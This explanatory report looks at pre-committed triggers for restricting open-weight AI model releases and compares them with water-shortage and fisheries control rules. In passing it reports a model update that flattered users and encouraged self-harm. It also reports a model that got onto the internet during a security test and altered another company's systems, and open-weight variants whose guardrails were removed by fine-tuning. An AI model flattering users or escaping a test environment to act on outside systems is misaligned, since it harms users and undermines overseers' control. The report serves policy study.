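# Designing pre-committed evidence triggers for tightening rules on open-weight model release

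## What is an open-weight model, and what is a pre-committed trigger?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A pre-committed trigger is a rule, written in advance, that changes a policy in a specified way when a chosen quantity reaches a set level. Such a rule appeals to people who worry about the misuse of open-weight models but do not want to restrict them on present evidence. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, took roughly that position in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). It found that the evidence justified neither restricting the publication of weights nor promising never to do so, and it advised the government to develop indicators and thresholds and be ready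 to act. That advice leaves open the hard parts, which are choosing the indicator, putting a number on the threshold and deciding what follows.

### Weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful answers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

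*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options for releasing a model. At one end, nobody outside the company can use it. Further along, users reach it through an app or send it requests from their own software, and some companies let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) while the weights stay on company servers. All of these are closed models, because users depend on an interface that the developer controls. Publishing the weights ends that dependence. A few developers also publish the training data and code, and only those models are "open source" in the usual sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

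In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured this gap on a common index of test scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare only released models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap also depends on the skill. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026.

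Giving away an expensive model can make commercial sense. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own computers.

### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people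 to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their open models, can remove a file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users. But anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. Limiting who may download the weights has also worked poorly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 as proof of how hard such limits are to enforce.

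Safeguards are also hard to preserve once a model's weights are released. Some are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out, and users who run the model themselves can leave them off. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo that. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, found thousands of variants on Hugging Face with every guardrail deliberately removed. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard, so developers can at most make this harder to do. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to be the best way to do that. It has worked in several experiments on biological knowledge, though one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear how it could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need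 much the same knowledge.

A developer that releases a model's weights also cannot, by default, see what people do with it, whereas a closed provider can watch for suspicious requests and ban the accounts behind them. However, many users of open-weight models rent time on a hosting company's machines, and Kapoor and colleagues think developers could arrange some monitoring with those hosts. The largest models also need hardware and skill that few people have, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This barrier will not protect against misuse of smaller models that later become as capable.

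### What openness is good for

Permanence is also an attraction of open-weight models. A hospital or laboratory that builds on one knows that no supplier will change it or switch it off. Developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, and Kapoor and colleagues say this has made published research impossible to repeat. Running a model on one's own machines also keeps confidential data in-house and is often cheaper. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, expects price and control to keep drawing businesses to open-weight models whether or not American companies supply them.

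Mozilla gives examples of what people do with this freedom. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Open weights also help safety research, some of which requires looking inside the model, and AISI uses them for part of its own work. A political argument for open weights is that when only a few companies hold the weights, those companies alone decide what a model may say.

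Kapoor and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to openness, note two limits to its benefits. Nobody can trace the source of a bias from a model's weights without the training data, and open models do little to reduce concentration in the chip market. The design of a trigger also depends on which benefits require the most capable models. The cassava app doesn't require one, so a restriction on only frontier models would not affect it. Such a restriction would hurt safety research on the newest systems and security teams that want to run a strong model on their own servers.

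### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. For example, a model that can explain how to pick a lock adds little, because many books already explain it. To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues first identify a threat and the people who might carry it out, then establish how serious the threat already is and what defences exist. Next, they look for evidence that open models make the threat worse and ask how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, they state their uncertainties and assumptions.

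They checked seven published misuse studies against this scheme and found six incomplete. When they applied the scheme themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers had long had tools for that. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could tune an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop.

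The scheme's inventors admit that it cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits. Bengio and colleagues raise a separate problem, which is that each release may add only a little risk to the one before, but these additions can accumulate into a large increase.

### The parts of a trigger

Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam on the Colorado River, supplies water to Arizona, California and Nevada. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's dams, says that as late as 2005 there were no detailed rules for a shortage. The Secretary of the Interior signed a set of rules in December 2007, to run through 2026.

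These rules, the *Interim Guidelines for the Operation of Lake Powell and Lake Mead*, contain everything a trigger needs. The indicator is a forecast, made every August, of Lake Mead's height on the following January 1. A forecast is a leading indicator because it changes before the harm occurs, whereas a count of homes without water would be a lagging indicator. The threshold is 1,075 feet. The response is to cut the three states' combined water supply for the year from the usual 7.5 million acre-feet to 7.167 million (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot), and the text gives each state's portion. The decision-maker is the Secretary, who "shall use" the August forecast and so cannot wait for a more favorable one.

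The remaining part of a trigger is the default action, which is what happens after the threshold is crossed if nobody decides anything. At Lake Mead, the default is a cut in water deliveries. The August 2024 forecast was between 1,050 and 1,075 feet, so the Bureau of Reclamation ran the lake under shortage rules throughout 2025. If the guidelines had instead required the states to meet and agree on a cut whenever the forecast fell below 1,075 feet, the indicator and threshold would have been the same, but a failure to agree would have left deliveries at their full level. For open-weight models, the default in most places is publication because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, the developer alone decides whether to release the weights.

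A hard trigger, like the one at 1,075 feet, puts a restriction into force unless someone stops it. A soft trigger starts a review or closer monitoring. Lake Mead has both. AquaPedia's *2007 Interim Guidelines for Colorado River Operations* lists further shortage tiers at 1,050 and 1,025 feet, but below 1,000 feet, the most dangerous level, the only added requirement is that the Secretary consult the seven states of the river basin about what more to do.

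Some soft triggers go further and reopen a policy, requiring a named body to decide again by a set date without dictating the outcome. The expiry of the guidelines in 2026 reopened the whole arrangement in this way.

Under the lake rule, the shortage ends with the calendar year if the forecast climbs back above 1,075 feet. A restriction on publishing weights could end in the same way once defences improved. But a restriction imposed late applies only to models not yet published, because published weights can't be recalled.

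### Why commit in advance, and why not

Once a threshold is near, the people who would lose out if it were crossed have the most reason to argue that it is wrong. They can dispute the measurement, the level, or the authority of whoever set it. Years earlier, they do not know whether the rule will ever hurt them, so they can discuss it more or less on its merits.

One comparison is the Colorado River, where the states had years of notice that the 2007 guidelines would expire but could not agree on a replacement. *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows* (Von Kaenel, 2026) describes how the deadlock ended in August 2026, when the federal government imposed cuts that put the immediate burden on the river's Lower Basin and set up a possible legal fight between states. The Interior Department's new operating rules (2026) cover just two years. The comparison is imperfect because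 record lows would have made any bargain harder than in 2007. Still, a shortage rule was easier to write before the shortage became this severe.

An AI developer with a finished model is in a similar position because it has paid for the training and customers are waiting. Its objections to a dangerous-capability test may be sound, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether they are sound or just convenient. Delay also carries a risk. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released the model in question.

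The argument against pre-commitment is that a rule written early may fit later facts badly. The 2007 trigger fired as designed, but the cuts were sized for a milder shortage and proved too small. The states and Mexico added drought plans in 2019. *Colorado River 2007 Interim Guidelines And Drought Contingency Plans*, from the Water Education Foundation, records that in 2020 Arizona and Nevada left an extra 200,000 acre-feet in the lake and Mexico left 41,000. The reservoirs still fell to record lows.

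Rules for AI become outdated much sooner. The low estimate of marginal risk from automated flaw-finding dates from February 2024. In April 2026, AISI found that two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. A threshold based on the earlier estimate would have needed rewriting within about two years. Early rules can also be too strict and hold back models that turn out to be harmless. For both reasons, officials usually want an override that lets them stop a trigger from taking effect, but the commitment becomes weaker as the override becomes easier to use.

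Wildlife and fisheries managers have dealt with this problem for decades. Their general approach, adaptive management, is to act under uncertainty, monitor the results, and change policy in response, in ways planned beforehand. The first policy is provisional, and the plan should list the results that would change it.

A harvest control rule, a stricter device from fisheries, is a formula agreed in advance that converts an estimate of a fish stock into a permitted catch or fishing rate. When the estimate falls far enough, the formula lowers the permitted fishing, so nobody has to negotiate the size of the cut that year.

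## Which triggers for open-weight models have been proposed or adopted?

The most detailed official design is still NTIA's July 2024 report. In its *Policy Approaches* chapter, the agency weighed three options: restrict the publication of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act, or accept and even promote openness. Restriction might make biological weapons harder to obtain, but it would slow safety research and achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Promoting openness would leave the government less able to anticipate risks. NTIA chose monitoring, though it acknowledged that this would take a lot of money and expertise and could burden small companies.

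### NTIA's three steps

In its *Recommendations*, NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. The evidence would come from audits of models and from research inside and outside government. Officials would evaluate it by comparing indicators with thresholds chosen beforehand. They would keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones, and give each risk at least one leading indicator, a threshold for every indicator and a set of possible responses.

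The plan includes tests of closed models because what they can do today is a fair guide to what open models will do later. NTIA called the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and its appearance in open ones the "policymaking runway", and wanted the government to keep measuring it. By Raschka's figures, it was about three months in December 2026.

NTIA distrusted thresholds based on size alone. The executive order that commissioned its report had defined the models of concern partly as those with tens of billions of parameters. Meta then released Llama 3 8B, which has only eight billion parameters but outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA thought size and training computation were good enough for deciding which models to look at first, but not for deciding what to do about them.

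### A worked example

NTIA's *Appendix* gives a sample entry for the list of risks, the risk that AI models let more people build a weapon. The two indicators are how much education a person still needs when a model is helping and how hard the materials are to get. Each indicator has four levels, which makes a grid of sixteen cells, and each cell holds one or more options.

The web version is easy to misread because it numbers the options from 1 to 4, while the grid uses 0 to 3. The worked example beneath the grid shows that 0 means doing nothing and that each of the other options has a number one lower in the grid. The version below replaces the numbers with words. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of certain classes, "materials" means restricting certain materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers' fine-tuning of closed models.

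| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
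| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

In NTIA's example, someone with a specialized master's degree can make a weapon with a model's help, using materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it heavily regulates sales of the materials, the case moves to the bottom row of the grid, where the response for a master's graduate is to do nothing. Under the grid, a defense elsewhere can therefore remove the need to restrict weights. If a later model enables a hobbyist to make the same weapon, the only option left is to restrict models, presumably because the materials are already tightly controlled.

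Restricting models appears in eleven of the sixteen cells but is the only option in two. In the other nine, the agency could choose something else and leave open weights unrestricted. It could, for example, choose fine-tuning controls, which apply only to closed models and would not stop anyone from fine-tuning an open one.

NTIA also left the agency free to do nothing, which makes this a soft and weak trigger. When an indicator meets its threshold, the government "should consider intervening", and the agency "may or may not decide to recommend" the options in each cell. There is no deadline for considering them, and developers can keep publishing if the agency never does.

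NTIA had reasons for this caution. It offered the grid as an illustration and wanted subject-matter experts to write the real ones. It did not examine in detail what legal authority the government had to restrict weights, and some commenters on its plans argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. But a later administration could drop the plan without breaking any commitment.

In a 2024 report, NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks of open-weight models. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export control that covered closed weights but not published ones, lasted only until May 2025. No agency appears to have published a list of risks with thresholds since NTIA's report.

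### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Such a commitment takes the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer agrees to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

Karnofsky's main example is much more specific than NTIA's grid. His tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise.

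A developer whose model reaches the tripwire may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Read literally, the storage condition rules out open release, because publishing the weights makes them available to everyone, including terrorists. Karnofsky sees a case for prohibiting the open release of any model with the tripwire capability, but he also thinks that some risks could justify tighter controls on closed models without justifying the loss of an open model's benefits. He does not settle whether any particular commitment makes sense for open models.

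Measuring the capability is difficult too, because the ideal experiment would have novices try to make a real weapon. Researchers could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute or, more cheaply, ask the model questions that are easier than the real job. A model that does badly on these questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests suggest the capability is near. The buffer would have to be wider for open-weight models, because a model that seems harmless in testing may do better with different fine-tuning or tools, and anyone can keep trying these after the model is published.

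The commitments that existed in 2024 were voluntary, and Karnofsky did not expect companies to keep voluntary promises when they could make a lot of money by breaking them. He hoped that regulators could start turning the workable ones into law in about two years, which would be now. He thought that in the meantime companies could include an escape clause that frees them if a competitor without such a commitment is close to building a more capable model. With that clause, a commitment might only ever bind the leading open-weight developer. Amazon, which trails Moonshot, could invoke the clause today if Moonshot had made no similar promise.

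### Tiered release

NTIA would have the government show that a model is dangerous before restricting it, whereas *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers show a model is safe before releasing its weights openly.

They also point to an inconsistency from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The three note that these benchmarks differ from Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard existed for determining whether it was.

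Under their proposal, most models would stay open. A model that exceeds a risk threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank shares health data. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to its weights. A model that nobody can release safely would stay closed.

The most important part of this scheme is its default. If the tests are late or the results are unclear, the developer does not publish, whereas under NTIA's plan it does. Withholding by default suits release because publication can't be reversed, but a slow or overcautious testing body could hold back harmless models indefinitely.

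Özcan and her coauthors do not set the scheme's thresholds. They leave that to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and admit that the institutes have different priorities. In the middle tier, a vetted researcher who downloads the weights can leak them, and Meta's failure to contain its first LLaMA model shows how easily that happens. The sandbox seems the safer of the two arrangements.

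### The argument over evidence

The designs also differ in how much proof they require before a government acts. This question became contentious in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Opponents called for "evidence-based" policy instead.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, answered that the best evidence of an AI catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself, which everyone hopes never to see. People who want to wait for evidence should therefore name the finding that would change their minds. If they refuse, others may fairly suspect that they want no regulation at all. Timing also matters, because a legislature that starts work only after a model crosses the threshold might need another two years to act.

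*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demands for more evidence helped delay regulation of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s. It proposes starting with rules that produce evidence, such as documentation and reporting requirements. Requiring developers to report what a model can do needs less justification than banning its release.

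Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied for the other side in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They still wanted evidence to guide policy, but also wanted policy to speed up evidence gathering through testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. The two camps are close on these practical steps. An earlier statement by Bommasani and other academics, which Transformer quotes, called for a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible policy responses. Such a blueprint would be a set of triggers, though the statement gave no numbers for them.

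The stronger argument for waiting is that restrictions can prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to judge them. NTIA warned that a ban on releasing weights would stop researchers and regulators from learning about the technology. This argument has some force, since outsiders do learn a lot from published models, but if they learn something alarming, the models are already out. Tests on closed models can supply much of the same information before any weights are released. A declared threshold also imposes little burden beyond the testing until some model reaches it, so Transformer's demand seems reasonable even to someone who thinks the present risk is small.

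### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) in total.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the model keeps its classification unless the developer persuades the Commission.

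The Act exempts developers of models below the threshold from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, if they publish the weights under a free and open-source license. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines limit the exemption to genuinely open licenses, so a model whose license bars commercial use does not qualify.

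Open models above the threshold lose the exemption. Their developers must test them, including by simulating attacks and misuse, then assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start imposing fines for breaking them.

None of this forbids a developer from publishing the weights of a model above the threshold. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot reach copies on other people's computers. A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that developers will struggle to monitor open models after release and relies mainly on safeguards beforehand.

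Computation has one great advantage as an indicator, which is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Its link to danger is looser. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, used 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, has more parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its figure is 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold, yet it beat the Llama model on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. The presumption covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

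The Act gives the Commission two ways to correct such mistakes. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This makes the threshold easier to keep up to date than one that only a new law can change, but also easier to loosen.

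### The American framework of 2026

The US government has ordered a classified test that comes closer to measuring danger. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and does not mention open weights.

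The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework on August 3. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it disclosed neither the document nor the measures used in the tests. Public accounts of how the framework treats open-weight models therefore rely on leaks, which differ slightly. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports more narrowly that the framework disclaims any restriction on open models after they are released. That wording would leave room for a review before release.

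A third version, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites people familiar with the matter, who add that open-weight models exempt at first might face review after a breakthrough in capability. If that is right, the framework contains a trigger of sorts for open weights, but the public does not know what counts as a breakthrough. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced that the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the public still did not know which models were covered.

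One practical argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American scheme has no leverage over the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models, so a review might slow only American developers. Another is that open models trail the closed models the framework targets. But they trail by only months, and the exemption will start to matter once an open model is good enough at hacking to be worth reviewing.

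MacCarthy (2026) gives an example of the reported exemption's effect in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. That model would skip the review because its weights would be public, even though Meta could not undo this kind of release.

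The classified test is supposed to measure what a model can do, and reviewers can run it with the safeguards already removed. This answers the common objection that reviewing open models is pointless because users can strip out whatever safeguards the reviewers approved. MacCarthy replies instead that people can defeat the safeguards on closed models too, which is true but a weaker answer.

### Licensing in practice

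Within two weeks of the order, the government's actions cast doubt on how voluntary the framework is. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release in July.

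Adam Conner describes these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that no developer can safely refuse a request after the action against Anthropic. The Center is a progressive think tank with many complaints about this administration, though Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion about licensing in June.

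The framework remains voluntary on paper. Just Security says the administration could not lawfully have made it compulsory without authority from an existing or new statute, and expects that courts would quickly block an attempt. In the June episode, the Commerce Department used export controls instead of the framework. They worked because Anthropic could switch its models off, which it could not have done if the weights had been public.

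The government moved quickly in June, but Anthropic had no public threshold from which to know in advance what would trigger or end a restriction. Of the five schemes below, only the EU's ties a legal duty to a published number, and that duty is to test and report, not to withhold the weights.

| Scheme | Indicator | Threshold | Response | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
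| NTIA (proposal) | Skill and materials still needed to build a weapon | Illustrative grid only | Options to consider | An unnamed agency | Publication continues |
| Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment (proposal) | Tests of a model's advice on weapons | Example: a novice has more than a 10% chance of success | No deployment without safeguards; rule for open release left undecided | The developer, and later a regulator | The model waits, if the developer keeps its promise |
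| Özcan and colleagues (proposal) | Risk tests still to be designed | None yet | Open release, vetted access or no release | Safety institutes set standards; developers apply them | No open release |
| EU AI Act (law) | Training computation | 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports; publication still allowed | European Commission | The duties apply |
| US framework (voluntary) | Classified test of hacking ability | Secret | Up to 30 days of government access; open models reportedly exempt | Director of the NSA | Publication continues |

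## How does a harvest control rule work in fisheries?

A harvest control rule usually tightens by degrees, whereas most of the proposed triggers for open-weight models have a single threshold. Fisheries managers set next year's catch from an estimate of how many fish are in the sea, because nobody can measure the number directly. AI testers also can't directly measure the quantity that matters to them.

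### From survey to catch limit

Scientists sample fish from research ships, collect records of what fishing boats land, and work out the ages of some of the fish. A statistical model, the stock assessment, combines these data into an estimate of spawning biomass, the total weight of fish old enough to breed. Managers compare the estimate with reference points, which are levels they fixed beforehand. A formula converts the result into a permitted fishing rate, the share of the stock that boats may catch in a year. Multiplying that rate by the size of the stock gives the catch limit in tonnes.

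The common form of the rule needs three reference points. The target rate is usually the one that should produce the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support year after year. The trigger biomass is the level below which fishing must slow down, and the limit is the level at which it must stop. Managers often express these two as percentages of unfished biomass, which is what the stock would weigh if nobody fished it. If F is the permitted rate and B the estimated biomass, then:

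- at or above the trigger, F = F(target)
- between the limit and the trigger, F = F(target) × (B − B(limit)) ÷ (B(trigger) − B(limit))
- at or below the limit, F = 0

Suppose a stock would weigh a million tonnes unfished, the target catch rate is 10 percent a year, and the trigger and limit are 40 percent and 10 percent of unfished biomass. At 400,000 tonnes, boats may take the full 10 percent, or 40,000 tonnes. If the stock falls to 250,000 tonnes, or 25 percent of its unfished level, the formula gives (25 − 10) ÷ (40 − 10), which is one half. The rate therefore drops to 5 percent and the catch to 12,500 tonnes. The catch has fallen by more than two-thirds, while the stock has shrunk by three-eighths. If the stock falls to the limit of 100,000 tonnes, fishing stops.

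Rules that look alike can differ in strictness. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Amendment 23 to the Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery Management Plan* (2010) describes a "40-10" rule for bottom-living fish off the US West Coast, with the same two percentages. But this rule reduces the catch, rather than the fishing rate, in a straight line as the stock shrinks. In the example, a stock at 25 percent would yield 20,000 tonnes, which is 8 percent of the fish, or four-fifths of the target rate. The bottom half of the line rarely applies, because a rebuilding plan replaces the formula once a stock falls below 25 percent.

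The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, also lowers the fishing rate it advises when a stock falls below a trigger. It advises zero catch when no level of fishing would give the stock a better-than-even chance of being back above the limit a year after the advice applies (ICES, 2024).

A slope also makes small disagreements about stock size matter less. With a single cut-off at 40 percent, whether the stock is at 39 or 41 percent would decide whether boats could fish at the full rate or not at all. On the slope, a stock at 39 percent can still be fished at about 97 percent of the target rate. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* (2016) cites a comparison of constant and sliding rules for tuna, in which the sliding rules generally left more fish in the sea for only slightly smaller annual catches.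 However, sliding rules that allowed larger catches from healthy stocks typically needed harsher cuts later, so catches varied more from year to year.

### The precautionary buffer

Stock estimates can be very rough. For Pacific hake in 2025, the Joint Canada-USA Scientific Review Group (2025) reported a best estimate of 67 percent of unfished biomass, with a 95 percent interval from 29 to 157 percent. A 40-10 rule would already be cutting the catch at the low end of that range, while at the high end the stock would be about one and a half times its average unfished size.

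ICES handles such errors by putting a second, higher level above the limit. Magnusson, in *Bpa*, a page of documentation for software that calculates it, gives the formula:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Blim is the limit, the spawning biomass that managers want to stay above. Bpa is the precautionary level, set 1.645σ above Blim on a logarithmic scale, where σ (sigma) is the standard error of the logarithm of spawning biomass in the latest year of the assessment. If σ is 0.3, the estimate should be within a factor of about 1.35 of the true value roughly two times out of three. In a normal distribution, only 5 percent of values lie more than 1.645 standard errors below the middle, so a stock estimated to be exactly at Bpa has about a 95 percent chance of truly being above the limit.

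With a limit of 100,000 tonnes and σ = 0.3, the precautionary level (Bpa) is about 164,000 tonnes. It would fall to 128,000 if better surveys halved σ to 0.15, and rise to 228,000 if worse surveys raised σ to 0.5. Without this buffer above the limit, uncertainty would favor those who want to keep fishing. Where managers use Bpa as the trigger, they act sooner when measurement is poor, which gives the fishing industry a reason to want good surveys.

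For blue whiting, a small relative of cod, ICES puts the limit at 1.5 million tonnes and the precautionary level, which is also the trigger, at 2.25 million. That ratio implies a σ of about 0.25. In its advice for 2026, ICES expected the stock to stay well above the trigger, but the recommended catch was still 41 percent lower than the 1,447,054 tonnes that ICES's *Blue whiting* (2025) records for the year before, because the same rate applied to a smaller stock yields fewer fish. North-east Arctic cod had fallen further. The Institute of Marine Research (2025), a Norwegian government body, placed it between the precautionary level and the limit, in a year when the quota was already above the scientific advice.

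The formula works only if σ reflects the assessment's real uncertainty. A model with overly rigid assumptions can underestimate its error, which would shrink the buffer just when it should be large. The US Pacific Fishery Management Council therefore sets minimum values for σ, according to its *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026). Before 2011, the council used a cruder method for stocks with poor data, typically cutting the catch by 25 percent for those with some biological information and by 50 percent for those with little beyond landing records.

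Changing σ cannot correct a limit that is in the wrong place. Lordan, Orio and colleagues (2022), in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)*, report that scientists have a plausible idea of unfished biomass for some New Zealand stocks, where fishing began recently, but that it is difficult to know for North Sea cod, which people have fished for centuries. The workshop considered a simpler system for setting limits but reached no consensus on it.

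Reference points also go out of date as predators, prey and the climate change. ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities 2022* treats those for maximum sustainable yield as valid for five to ten years at most. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compared rules on three stocks and found that rules that adapted to changing conditions kept more fish in the sea during poor periods and allowed larger catches in good ones. But this flexibility can also let managers lower a reference point to avoid cutting catches.

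### Trying the rule on simulated fish

Managers cannot test several rules on the same real stock and keep the best one, so since the late 1980s they have increasingly tested them in computer simulations, a practice called management strategy evaluation. In *Management strategy evaluation*, Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014) trace its first use in choosing a working rule to South Africa's anchovy fishery.

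The analysts first ask decision-makers what they want, such as large catches, steady catches or a low risk of collapse, and turn each aim into a number they can calculate. They then build a set of operating models, each a different mathematical account of how the stock might behave. Young fish might survive well in one model and badly for a decade in another, while in a third, what looks like one stock might be two that rarely mix. The analysts fit these models to past data where possible.

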